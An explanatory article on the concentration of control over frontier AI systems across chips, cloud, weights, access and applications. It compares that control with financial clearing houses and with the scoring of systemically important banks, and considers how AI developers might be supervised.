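# Who controls widely used AI systems: centralised and decentralised control, and the comparison with finance

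## What it means to control a widely used AI system

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code and other output in reply to written requests. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. Many other firms and public bodies build services on these models without owning any part of them. Control over an AI system is the power to decide who may use it and for what, how it behaves, and whether it runs. Control is centralised when one party or very few make those decisions, whether they are companies, states or international bodies. It is decentralised when many parties share the decisions and none can decide for the rest.

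"Control" has another use in debates about AI, where "loss of control" usually means a machine escaping human oversight. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in a way that covers both uses, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper adds that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. For example, a bank can have full control over its chatbot's tone but no say in whether the underlying model will still be available next month.

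### The layers of supply

Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, divide AI supply into hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks) and applications. A slightly different division works better for questions of control: chips, data centres and cloud, model weights, access over the network, and applications. It leaves out training data, which matter mostly before a model exists, and separates holding a model from granting access to it, because these are different powers.

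Suppose a customer types a question about a declined card into a bank's app. The chat program, which is the application, looks up the account, adds the bank's standing instructions (be polite, give no investment advice) and sends everything to the model. At this layer the bank can turn a customer away, read the conversations, rewrite the instructions or take the chat window down, but it cannot change the model.

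The bundle travels over the network to an access point run by either the model's developer or a cloud company that resells the model. Software there checks the bank's account, measures the text for billing and may screen the request and the reply against the terms of use. The operator has the widest powers in the chain. It can close the account, keep logs, raise the price, add a filter or put a newer version of the model behind the old name. The bank may find out about a new version only when its chatbot starts answering differently.

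The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are behind the access point. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it to behave differently. The developer or a cloud company keeps the weights of a hosted model, and users reach it over the network. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the bank could run one on its own machines, where the developer could not monitor it, charge for each request or recall it. The bank would also have to find and fix the model's faults itself.

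AI systems run in data centres, often ones owned by a cloud company. That company can end a developer's contract, which cuts off all the customers the developer serves from there. It can see how much computing the developer does and, depending on the technical arrangement, may also see what is being computed. The chipmaker can refuse to sell, choose whom to supply first and set the price. It ordinarily cannot switch off chips it has already delivered, so it has power over future capacity but little effect on the replies a system gives today.

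A single company may be able to cut off access at several of these points. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) finds that the large listed American AI companies each sold products in about two of the five BIS layers in the early 2000s and now sell in three or four. OpenAI and Anthropic are at the frontier of model development but have little presence in the markets for computing power and cloud services. A developer in that position can cut off the bank but can also be cut off by its own cloud supplier.

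### Three meanings of "centralised"

People who call AI centralised may mean that one party owns the systems, that one party operates them, or that one party makes the rules for them. Any one of these can easily be true without the others.

OpenAI's GPT-4 had one owner and two large sellers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that at the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products took 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft's products, which ran on the same family of models, took 30%. A defect in the model could have reached both companies' customers, but a customer turned away by one company might still have bought from the other. Meta owned Llama but let people download the weights, so any number of operators could run it. The licence excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users, but Meta would have had to enforce that term by legal means because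 it could not shut off copies that others had downloaded.

AI systems can also have different owners but depend on the same company to operate. For example, several competing developers may rent machines from one cloud company, and a failure there stops all their systems at once.

Rule-making power can be concentrated even where many companies compete. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are rivals, and each is active in most layers of supply, but all of them answer to one government. Frost and colleagues note that the market value of Chinese technology companies has fallen significantly since 2020, following reforms of the country's antitrust and data rules. Data from the research group Epoch AI, reported by Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, show the same pattern worldwide. The sample's 164 frontier models, all released in 2025, were spread about as widely as if twenty organisations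 had each released an equal number. Yet Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American ones 68, together roughly nine in ten.

A proposal to "decentralise AI" needs to specify which kind of control it would change. Breaking up a developer spreads ownership and adding a second host spreads operation, but neither prevents a government from giving orders to all the owners and hosts at once.

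### Why supply concentrates

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives the standard economic argument. Training a model is a large one-time cost, while serving each additional user costs little. If training costs *F*, serving one user costs *c*, and *n* people use the model, the average cost per user is *F/n + c*. If training costs $1 billion, the training cost per user is $100 at 10 million users and $2 at 500 million. A newcomer with few users has to charge more or lose money. One model also serves many industries with small adjustments, so its owner can spread the training cost over more users.

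Frontier training also needs computing power, data and experienced engineers, which are scarce, and the established developers secured them early. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one producer can serve it more cheaply than several. They expected lively competition among weaker models, which need fewer of the scarce inputs. They also observed that a single frontier producer would be the efficient outcome on cost alone, because rivals pay to train much the same model twice, but that this producer would have market power.

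The argument about cost has held up. Vipra and Korinek cited an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the hardware and energy cost of a final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, and puts frontier training programmes in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, assumes about $1.5 billion per run. These figures differ widely, and outsiders have to estimate such costs. A serious entrant also needs machines, and *Sovereign by necessity* puts the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3–5 billion.

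The predicted monopoly has not emerged. When Korinek and Vipra revised their paper in September 2024, 14 companies had models that placed above the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking, and xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. They described the competition as fierce but still worried that the market could tip towards monopoly, as digital platforms did in the 2000s. In that scenario, many entrants lose money for years, most give up, and the survivors collect monopoly profits. The market could also tip in a way peculiar to AI, because a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster than its rivals can.

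Figures for 2026 show no tipping so far, though they disagree about how concentrated the market is. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares:

$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and one with four equal firms scores 2,500. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the index for language-model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. The top four firms still hold 81% of the market. The paper classes the market as "moderately concentrated", apparently using the 2,500 threshold for high concentration that US agencies adopted in 2010. The agencies lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, so the market is still highly concentrated by the newer standard.

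Akimitsu arrives at a much lower figure, 1,149 for July 2026. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose. People who use such a service have already made switching easy, so their habits probably overstate how dispersed the whole market is. His more useful finding is the comparison between layers:

| Layer or step | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
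| Frontier-model use on OpenRouter | 19% (largest provider) | 1,149 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 |
| AI accelerators (the main chips for AI) | 86% (one firm) | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest of three firms) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
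| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Model developers get most of the public attention, but on this scale they are the least concentrated part of the chain. Akimitsu also explains why the parties near the bottom have more power through withholding supply than through raising prices. An input's price affects the cost of the finished product in proportion to the input's share of that cost, so if an input makes up 1% of the cost of a chip, a 10% rise in its price raises the chip's cost by only about 0.1%. Without the input, however, the chip cannot be made. China, for example, put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

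### Dependence and failure

Frost and colleagues report that by the end of 2025, the largest listed AI companies accounted for 30–40% of stock-market value in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. AI-related investment came to about 4.9% of US GDP that year. These figures show an economy's financial exposure to the companies, which is not quite the same as how much a day without their services would disrupt it. That disruption depends on whether users have substitutes. Akimitsu cites research on natural disasters in which damage to a supplier hurt its customers most when they bought something specific and hard to replace. For the bank, the disruption would depend on whether another model could take over the chat window by the afternoon, with the bank's instructions and safety tests still valid.

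If a bank's chatbot depends on an AI provider that nothing could replace, the bank has a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. Losing the chatbot would be a nuisance for one bank, but trouble at a provider that also serves the bank's competitors, its payment processor and its fraud-detection supplier could spread much further. The risk that trouble in one place spreads until a whole system stops working is called systemic risk. Vipra and Korinek describe several ways trouble could spread from a provider. Errors in a base model can pass into the versions that customers adapt from it, and so can the effects of an attacker tampering with the training data. A provider can also withdraw access unilaterally, which they think could be catastrophic for businesses built on the model.

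Writers on AI safety often use "systemic risk" more broadly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses it for harms that emerge from AI's place in society without anyone intending them, including mass unemployment, the erosion of shared knowledge and the concentration of power. Here the term has the narrower meaning that financial regulators use.

### The case for each side

One argument for central control is that someone can act when a model proves harmful. If a hosted model turns out to help people break into computer networks, its developer can correct or withdraw it for every user, and a government has only a few companies to regulate. Nobody can do the same for weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Developers with fewer competitors may also be less hasty. Vipra and Korinek accept that competition can push developers to release products sooner and spend less on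 safety research, and that a concentrated industry has more reason to consider the harm it might cause.

The case for dispersed control starts from the risk that a single controller will make a mistake that affects everyone, or act for its own benefit. A provider that also sells its own services has a motive to cut off customers who compete with it. Large companies can also use their market power to gain political power, and a regulator may come to serve the few firms it oversees. Korinek and Vipra think that if AI systems become far more capable, concentration in this market could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. When there are many owners, hosts and rule-makers, the others can keep operating if one makes a bad decision, and users can switch to them.

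People disagree about central control of AI largely because they fear different failures. Those who think the next models could do irreversible damage will accept a good deal of central power so that a dangerous system can be recalled. Others expect ordinary faults and self-interest, and they want alternatives so that nobody is stuck with a wrong decision.

### Why finance is the usual comparison

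Banks, payment networks and exchanges are mostly private firms running services that nearly everyone needs, and public authorities license them, inspect them and sometimes close them. Frontier AI is also a widely needed service run mostly by private firms, but it has only parts of that public oversight. Vipra and Korinek suggested in 2023 that the leading developers might need to be regulated like public utilities, with duties on price, quality and equal access. Frost and colleagues, writing from the Bank for International Settlements, want overseers to monitor how far the whole system depends on the same computing power, cloud services and models. Finance also has a long record of deliberately concentrating some functions and separating others.

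Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that lawmakers fall into an "analogy trap" when they treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, because each comparison brings rules that miss part of the problem. Product rules, for example, focus on the moment of sale, after the developer has made the choices that matter. The paper proposes treating some AI systems as actors in society alongside people, states and enterprises, and dividing authority over these systems among several centres that check one another. The warning about analogies is fair, but the alternative draws attention towards the systems at a time when identifiable companies and governments hold all the controls described above.

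The comparison with finance is weakest when people can copy the AI system. A supervisor that closes a bank can freeze its accounts and transfer its deposits to another bank. Closing the developer of an open-weight model can stop the next version, but all the copies people have already downloaded will keep working.

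## Clearing houses: what finance gained and lost by centralising a critical function

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of electricity. When two banks sign a thirty-year interest-rate contract directly with each other, each depends on the other being able to pay for thirty years. A clearing house, or central counterparty (CCP), removes that dependence by becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so both banks owe it instead of each other. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed to move all standard derivatives into clearing houses.

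### How a clearing house works

When two members agree a trade, the clearing house replaces their contract with two new ones, one between itself and each side. Its positions are equal and opposite, so if the price moves, it collects from one member what it owes to another and neither gains nor loses as long as everybody pays.

A clearing house also nets debts. Suppose A owes B 100, B owes C 100 and C owes A 90. After netting, A owes the clearing house 10, B owes nothing and C receives 10, so a single net payment of 10 from A to C, through the clearing house, replaces debts of 290. This matters most if A goes bankrupt before paying. Without netting, B could lose 100 and might then fail to pay C, while C would still owe 90 to A's administrators. With netting, the shortfall is 10, and the clearing house has to cover it.

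The clearing house takes collateral, called margin, to cover its losses if a member fails. Each member deposits an initial margin, which should cover the likely loss over the few days it takes to dispose of a failed member's positions. As prices move, the clearing house asks the losing side for more, sometimes on the same day. If a member cannot pay, the clearing house declares it in default, takes over its positions, and hedges them or auctions them to other members.

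Sometimes the margin is too small for the loss. Clearing houses therefore fix in advance whose money goes next, in an order known as the default waterfall. Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018) gives the order at that Stockholm clearing house once a defaulter's margin has run out:

1. the defaulter's own contribution to a shared default fund;
2. a layer of the clearing house's own money, called junior capital;
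3. the other members' contributions to the fund for that market, in proportion to their size;
4. a second layer of the clearing house's own money;
5. the members' contributions to a general fund for all its markets;
6. further payments that the members have guaranteed.

### Lehman's swaps in London

The US investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. It had a large portfolio of interest-rate swaps at LCH.Clearnet in London. In these contracts, one side typically pays a fixed rate and the other a variable one. LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008) lists 66,390 trades in five currencies. The $9 trillion is the notional value, the sum on which the parties calculate interest. Nobody owed that amount, but even a small move in rates could have cost a great deal.

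LCH.Clearnet declared the default at 09:15 and immediately stopped Lehman and its customers from trading, according to Financial News. By 09:40 the six traders on duty had begun hedging, adding trades that would gain if Lehman's lost. Member banks took turns lending experienced traders for this work, under a plan they had helped design. On 23 September LCH.Clearnet (2008) reported that its risk exposure had fallen by more than 90%. Between 24 September and 3 October it auctioned the hedged swaps to its members, one currency at a time.

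The whole operation used about a third of Lehman's margin, according to the BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), so neither the clearing house nor its members lost money. Lehman had derivatives at clearing houses in several countries, and all but one closed them out within weeks without using up Lehman's collateral. If the swaps had been private contracts, each of Lehman's counterparties would have had to replace its own trades in the same week of panic.

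In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that all standardised over-the-counter derivatives (those that firms trade directly instead of on an exchange) should go through clearing houses, also called central counterparties. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, also lists a duty to report every contract to a central record and higher capital requirements for contracts that are not centrally cleared in *Derivatives Markets and Central Counterparties*. By late 2018 clearing houses handled almost two-thirds of over-the-counter interest-rate derivatives by notional value, according to *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* (2018).

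Limiting clearing to "standardised" contracts left a large gap. The insurer AIG needed a government rescue in 2008 after selling credit default swaps, which are contracts that protect the buyer against defaults on debt. The finance economist Darrell Duffie pointed out the following year that most of AIG's swaps were not standard, so no clearing house would have taken them. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Credit Default Swap Clearing Plan Won't Work* also reports his warning that most information about credit default swaps would stay confidential even after clearing. Clearing lets the clearing house and its supervisor see more of a market, but outsiders may learn very little.

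### How central clearing can increase exposure

Two banks that trade several kinds of derivative with each other can net across them. If a bank owes its counterparty 50 on credit derivatives and the counterparty owes it 50 on interest-rate swaps, neither has much to lose if the other defaults. If they move only the swaps to a clearing house, the bank still owes its counterparty 50 and has a separate claim of 50 on the clearing house. Central clearing lets a bank net one kind of contract across all its counterparties, but the bank can no longer net those contracts against its other business with each of them.

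Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, worked out when the gain is larger than the loss. The simplest version of their model has *N* dealers and *K* classes of derivative. Each pair of dealers has a position in every class, and these positions are independent, equally large on average and as likely to favour one side as the other. A dealer's expected exposure is the average amount that others owe it after netting, ignoring collateral.

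When a dealer adds up *K* independent positions with one counterparty, gains and losses partly cancel, so the typical total grows with √*K* instead of *K*. The dealer has *N* − 1 counterparties. Leaving out a constant that appears on both sides, its expected exposure without clearing is (*N* − 1)√*K*. If one class moves to a clearing house, the dealer has *K* − 1 classes left with each counterparty, plus one position at the clearing house that nets *N* − 1 positions. Clearing therefore lowers expected exposure only if

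$$(N-1)\sqrt{K-1} + \sqrt{N-1} < (N-1)\sqrt{K}$$

which simplifies to

$$K < \frac{N^2}{4(N-1)}$$

For 12 dealers the limit is 144/44, or about 3.3, so clearing one class helps if there are at most three classes in all.

| Classes of derivative | Exposure with no clearing | Exposure with one class cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 22.4 |

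The same arithmetic shows why several clearing houses can do worse than one. With four classes and 12 dealers, a single clearing house for all four classes would cut expected exposure from 22.0 to 6.6. Four clearing houses with one class each would cut it only to 13.3, about twice as high, because a dealer could no longer set a debt at one against a claim at another. That is still much better than no clearing. The bad outcome in this example is the intermediate stage, when only one of the four classes is centrally cleared.

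Real markets do not fit the model's assumptions exactly. Interest-rate contracts are by far the largest class, and clearing them is more likely to help than clearing an average class. *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?* extends the model to other patterns of trading and finds cases in which clearing raises the average exposure but makes it less variable. A regulator who worries mostly about rare, very large losses might accept that trade-off. The model also leaves out what happened after Lehman failed, when one organisation could hedge and sell the whole book.

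That advantage also shrinks as clearing houses multiply. Sourbes, in *CCPs confront the difficult maths of default management*, notes that LCH.Clearnet was the only clearing house for interest-rate swaps in 2008. There are now more, with the same members. If a large bank fails, several clearing houses may need the surviving members to lend traders and bid in auctions at the same time.

### One trader's default at Nasdaq Clearing

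Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, was the only private individual among the members of Nasdaq Clearing's commodities market. In 2018 he had bet heavily that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. On Monday 10 September the gap widened by €5.56. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and Nasdaq Clearing had set its margin to cover changes of up to about €4. Aas could not pay that day's margin call in full, and the clearing house declared him in default at 08:20 the next morning.

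Nasdaq Clearing invited four members to bid for Aas's positions in a closed auction, because it thought a wider sale might push prices further. The auction left a loss of €114 million beyond what Aas had put up. Nasdaq (2018) reported that €7 million of this came from its own junior capital and €107 million from the other members' default fund, nearly two-thirds of the €166 million the fund had held. More than 160 firms had to refill the fund within days, each paying about 68% of its previous contribution. The power company Statkraft had to pay €5 million (*EUR 5m to default fund*, 2018). Aas later agreed to let his creditors liquidate his estate, and Nasdaq promised the members a proportional share of anything it recovered (*Update on Commodities Member Default*, 2018).

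The BIS analysis finds weaknesses in the margin that were unrelated to that Monday's extreme price move, which Nasdaq called a "Black Swan", an event too rare to plan for. Nasdaq Clearing had given Aas a 50% discount on the assumption that German and Nordic prices would keep moving together. It also charged him nothing extra for the size of his position, although he held a large part of a shrinking market and selling out would be expensive. Lehman's book was much bigger, but its positions were fairly balanced and there were plenty of buyers.

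Nasdaq nonetheless maintained that the default "showed that our system worked", as Buli reported for Reuters in 2021. The claim has some merit, because the market stayed open, the clearing house paid what it owed, and the losses stopped at the third step of the waterfall. But the members who paid had not made Aas's bet or set his margin.

Clearing houses elsewhere have failed outright. The BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts three in the previous 50 years, in Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. The one in Hong Kong stayed closed for four days until the government put in HK$1 billion. Three failures in half a century is a good record, though most of that period came before the G20 decision, when less depended on clearing houses. Large banks and clearing houses can also weaken each other. A failing bank leaves the clearing house with losses, and the clearing house then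 asks the surviving banks for money when they can least spare it.

### Who governs a clearing house

A clearing house may belong to its members, to an outside company or to a government. Nasdaq Clearing belongs to the Nasdaq group, which earns money when people trade. Low margins attract traders, and a default costs the owner only its own layers of the waterfall. European law required Nasdaq Clearing to put in a sum equal to 25% of its minimum regulatory capital, spread across all its markets. In the commodities market, this meant that €7 million of the owner's money would be used before €166 million of the members'. The BIS reports that some observers suspect competition for business may influence margins. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* says that for-profit clearing houses may need to pay particular attention to conflicts between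 income and safety.

Members generally want the clearing house's owner to risk more of its own money, and each wants strict margins for the other members. Some can leave if they dislike the terms. One Nasdaq member gave notice that it would leave after the default because of the concentration of risk there, according to *BIS slams Nasdaq Clearing for risk management failures*. Giving members control would let those who bear the losses make more of the decisions, but established members could then use the entry rules to keep competitors out. European law tries to prevent this by requiring objective, transparent and non-discriminatory entry rules.

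Public supervisors oversee clearing houses partly because neither owners nor members bear all the losses when one fails. In April 2012 central banks and securities regulators issued the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures to support the G20's clearing requirement, according to the BIS's *New standards for financial market infrastructures issued by CPSS-IOSCO*. On governance, the BIS lists a high priority for safety, explicit support for financial stability, clear lines of responsibility that outsiders can see, and procedures for handling members' conflicts of interest. The principles are not formally binding, but European supervisors use them to interpret binding laws.

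Sweden's financial supervisor applied them to Nasdaq Clearing. Finansinspektionen's *Warning and administrative fine* (2021) found that the clearing house set one minimum capital requirement for each category of member, however large the risks a particular member took. It checked members' finances once a year, using their latest annual reports, and until late 2018 its annual review did not assess whether they had the staff and systems to manage their positions. The supervisor fined the clearing house SEK 300 million, which a court later reduced to SEK 250 million (Finansinspektionen, *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*). The decision also covered a configuration error in the margin calculations, but Finansinspektionen (2021) said it had not established that this error caused the 2018 losses.

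Nasdaq Clearing had held its European authorisation since March 2014, but the supervisor opened these investigations only after the default. Although the supervisor had a single place to monitor, nobody fixed the entry rules in time.

### What carries over to AI

Firms accept a clearing house's rules because they need access to its market. A body that controlled access to frontier models, or to the computing power behind them, could use the same leverage to make every developer pass common safety tests and report incidents in a common form. Supervisors would then have one set of records to inspect. But as AIG's swaps suggest, the riskiest business may not fit the standard form, and so may fall outside such an arrangement. In AI, a check on access could miss open-weight models and systems that a developer uses only inside the company.

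The gatekeeper would also be a new single point of failure. LCH.Clearnet's plan worked because the clearing house itself was still running when a member failed. If the only access point for several AI models broke down, customers would lose all those models at once, including the ones they had kept as backups.

A clearing house can match every derivatives position with its opposite because one side's loss is the other side's gain. Harm from AI errors cannot be netted in this way. When a faulty model writes the same security hole into a thousand companies' software, other companies do not become safer by the same amount, and correct medical advice to one patient does not cancel wrong advice to another.

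Developers could share the financial cost of such harm by paying into a compensation fund with a fixed order of payment. The fund could reimburse a company for a break-in, but it could not make stolen records secret again or reverse an injury. It would also be weak insurance if a fault in one widely used model produced thousands of claims on the same day.

Setting the contributions would be even harder. Nasdaq Clearing had years of daily electricity prices, yet it prepared for a move of €4 and the actual move was €5.56. There is no daily price for the harm an AI model might do, so a fund's managers would have much less evidence for deciding how much each developer should deposit.

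## Systemically important banks, and proposals to treat AI companies the same way

A whole market depends on its clearing house. Some ordinary banks have also grown so large, and owe so much to so many other firms, that a government would probably rescue them rather than let them collapse. People call these banks "too big to fail". Since 2011 regulators have published a list of them and held them to stricter rules. Legal scholars want similar treatment for technology companies, and since late 2025 US officials have had to consider whether AI companies are becoming too big to fail.

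### Moral hazard

A bank borrows most of its funding from depositors and other lenders. The rest is its shareholders' money, known as capital. Shareholders bear the bank's losses until the capital runs out.

Suppose a bank can make an investment that is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 20. On average, the investment loses 5. But if the bank has only 5 of capital, its shareholders will either gain 10 or lose 5, for an average gain of 2.5. The lenders bear the other 15 of any loss. They would normally protect themselves by charging more interest or refusing to lend, but they have little reason to do so if they expect a government rescue. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take more risk because someone else will bear the loss.

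More capital helps in two ways. If the same bank had 20 of capital, its lenders would lose nothing. Its shareholders would also have no reason to make the investment, because they would bear the whole loss.

### How regulators score a bank

In November 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published measures against the systemic and moral hazard risks of the largest financial institutions, along with a first list of banks, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The scoring method comes from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that sets international standards. The rules in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* measure how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy and leave aside how likely the failure is. Supervisors collect 13 figures from the 75 largest banks and a few others. The figures fall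 into five categories, each worth 20% of the score:

- size, meaning everything the bank has lent, invested or promised;
- business across national borders;
- debts to and claims on other financial firms;
- how hard the bank would be to replace, for example in payments or in holding securities for customers;
- complexity, for example in derivatives or in assets with no market price.

For each figure, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for all banks in the sample and multiply by 10,000, which gives a result in basis points. Leaving aside one cap, the overall score is

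$$\text{score} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i w_i \frac{x_i}{X_i}$$

where *x* is the bank's amount for one indicator, *X* is the sample total and *w* is the indicator's weight.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives the total for size at the end of 2024 as €112.282 trillion. A bank with 4% of that, about €4.5 trillion, scores 400 basis points for size. Size has a weight of 20%, so it adds 80 points to the bank's overall score, which is not enough on its own to reach the list's cut-off of 130. A bank with 4% of every total would have an overall score of 400.

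Banks above the cut-off go into "buckets", and those in higher buckets must hold more capital. The list of 25 November 2026 has 29 banks, the same number as each year since 2023 (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*).

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | none |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
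| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | seven, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | sixteen, including Deutsche Bank, MUFG and Wells Fargo |

The percentages apply to a bank's assets after supervisors have weighted them for risk. BNP Paribas moved from the second bucket to the third in 2026. A bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would need another €5 billion of shareholders' money to make the same move. The US Federal Reserve sets its own buffers for the American banks on the list.

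Regulators try to keep the top bucket empty so that a bank near the bucket's threshold knows further growth would be expensive. If a bank did enter it, the Basel Committee would add another bucket above it with a higher surcharge.

The formula gives replaceability less influence than its 20% weight suggests. In 2013 the committee found that this category was raising the scores of banks that dominated payments, underwriting and custody by more than it had intended, so it capped the category score at 500. Replaceability can therefore add at most 100 points to a bank's overall score. A bank that nobody could replace, but that was small in every other respect, would miss the cut-off unless supervisors used their judgement to add it. An earlier version of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* includes the example of a hypothetical bank that holds a fifth of all assets in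 custody. The bank would score 837 for replaceability without the cap. The cap lowers its overall score from about 350 to 283, which moves it down one bucket.

Besides meeting the surcharge, banks on the list must issue debt that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares when a bank is about to fail, so that investors pay for the losses instead of taxpayers. They must also prepare plans for their own orderly closure, known as living wills. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) describes both duties.

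The Basel rules also guard against governments favouring their own banks. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, while foreign supervisors need a stronger justification to raise it. An international list of AI companies would probably need a similar rule, because most of the leading developers are based in two countries that regard them as national assets.

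### How well the bank rules have worked

The COVID-19 pandemic was the first serious test of the rules. The legal scholars Werbach and Zaring argue in *Systemically Important Technology* (2023) that the largest banks passed easily, since they survived the shock and helped distribute emergency aid to businesses. This is fairly weak evidence that the rules worked, because governments were also supporting the banks' borrowers, and the outcome doesn't show how much of the banks' resilience came from their extra capital.

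The failure of Credit Suisse in 2023 is less encouraging. The bank was on the list of systemically important banks and had the capital and closure plan that the rules required. But when its customers lost confidence, the Swiss government arranged for UBS, another bank on the list, to buy it with public support.

Evidence on size is hard to interpret. The Basel Committee's total for size grew by 69% between 2013 and 2024, but the sample changed and the figures include inflation. The figures also do not show whether the listed banks grew more slowly than they would have without the surcharge. The formula measures each bank's share of the total, so if all the banks doubled in size together, every score would stay the same.

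### Proposals to copy the list

In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that Congress created in 2010, can extend bank-style supervision to other financial companies. Werbach and Zaring describe how hard this was. When the council proposed to designate the insurer MetLife for this supervision, the company submitted more than 21,000 pages in its defence. The council designated it anyway by nine votes to one, but a federal court overturned the decision in 2016. A large AI company could also afford to contest a designation in the same way.

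Werbach and Zaring want Congress to create a category of "systemically important network institutions" and a Technology Stability Oversight Council to choose them. The council would include the communications, competition and cybersecurity regulators, with the Federal Reserve as a link to finance. It would judge companies by their size, how connected they are and how easily they could be replaced. The preliminary list of candidates includes cloud providers, video-meeting services and online payment processors, but not Facebook, because losing touch with friends for a day does less economic damage than losing access to money.

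Their best evidence for looking beyond the largest companies is a study by the research organisation RAND. US-listed companies must disclose customers that account for more than 10% of their sales, and RAND used these disclosures to map which companies depend on which others. It then estimated how much the whole economy would lose if one company's revenue fell by 1%. Amazon caused the largest estimated loss, $77 billion, but GoDaddy, which registers internet domain names, caused the largest loss in proportion to its revenue. The method is crude, since it misses smaller customers and treats every dollar of sales as equally important, but it shows why a list based on size alone would leave out some critical suppliers.

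Companies on the list would have to run emergency drills once or twice a year, write living wills and keep a "rainy-day" fund to pay for repairs in a crisis. Werbach and Zaring focus mostly on what happens when a company stops working.

Lindsay Sain Jones and Tim Samples think this is too narrow. In a 2022 paper, summarised in Oxford Law Blogs' *On the Systemic Importance of Digital Platforms*, they argue that a platform can be systemically important because of the harm it does while operating normally, such as helping people interfere in elections or damaging users' mental health. They note that US law already lets regulators designate a financial company because its ongoing activities threaten stability, even if it is in no danger of failing. This broader test suits AI better in one respect, because a model can do harm while working normally, for example by helping criminals break into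 computers. But the test would be much harder to apply, because supervisors can add up a bank's debts but would have to argue about how much a platform had harmed an election.

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control of things they care about, such as a reliable food supply, through disruption alone. They say this could happen with AI far less capable than the superintelligence that most warnings about loss of control describe. If they are right, this is another reason for making a company's duties depend partly on how many essential activities rely on it, because rules based only on how powerful its models are would miss some of the risk.

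### How an AI developer would score

The bank formula gives strange results for AI. One estimate mentioned earlier put OpenAI's share of the market for language-model services at 34% in early 2026. That would be 3,400 basis points for size, which would add 680 points to its overall score and put it above the fifth bucket even with zeros in the other four categories. On OpenRouter, the largest provider had 19%, which would add 380 points and put that provider in the third bucket with the same zeros. The choice of data source makes a difference of 300 points, or three buckets.

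The Basel thresholds suit an industry with dozens of large firms, so a version for AI companies would need different ones. The missing data are a more serious problem.

| Category | Possible measure for AI | What supervisors would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | share of all requests, or of spending | comparable figures from every developer, and what people use the answers for |
| Connections | firms and public services that rely on the model | which of their suppliers also use it |
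| Replaceability | time and cost of moving to another model | results from customers that have actually tried |

Usage figures alone could mislead, because a million requests for help with birthday messages matter less than a few thousand from a hospital's emergency department. A count of direct customers would miss a bank whose fraud-detection supplier uses the model without the bank knowing. Some customers can also replace a model more easily than others. Someone who uses a chatbot to edit letters can switch in a minute, but a company that has spent months testing a model for insurance claims may need months to approve another.

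For a developer of open-weight models, size measured by share of usage would overstate the immediate damage from bankruptcy, because users could keep running the copies they had downloaded.

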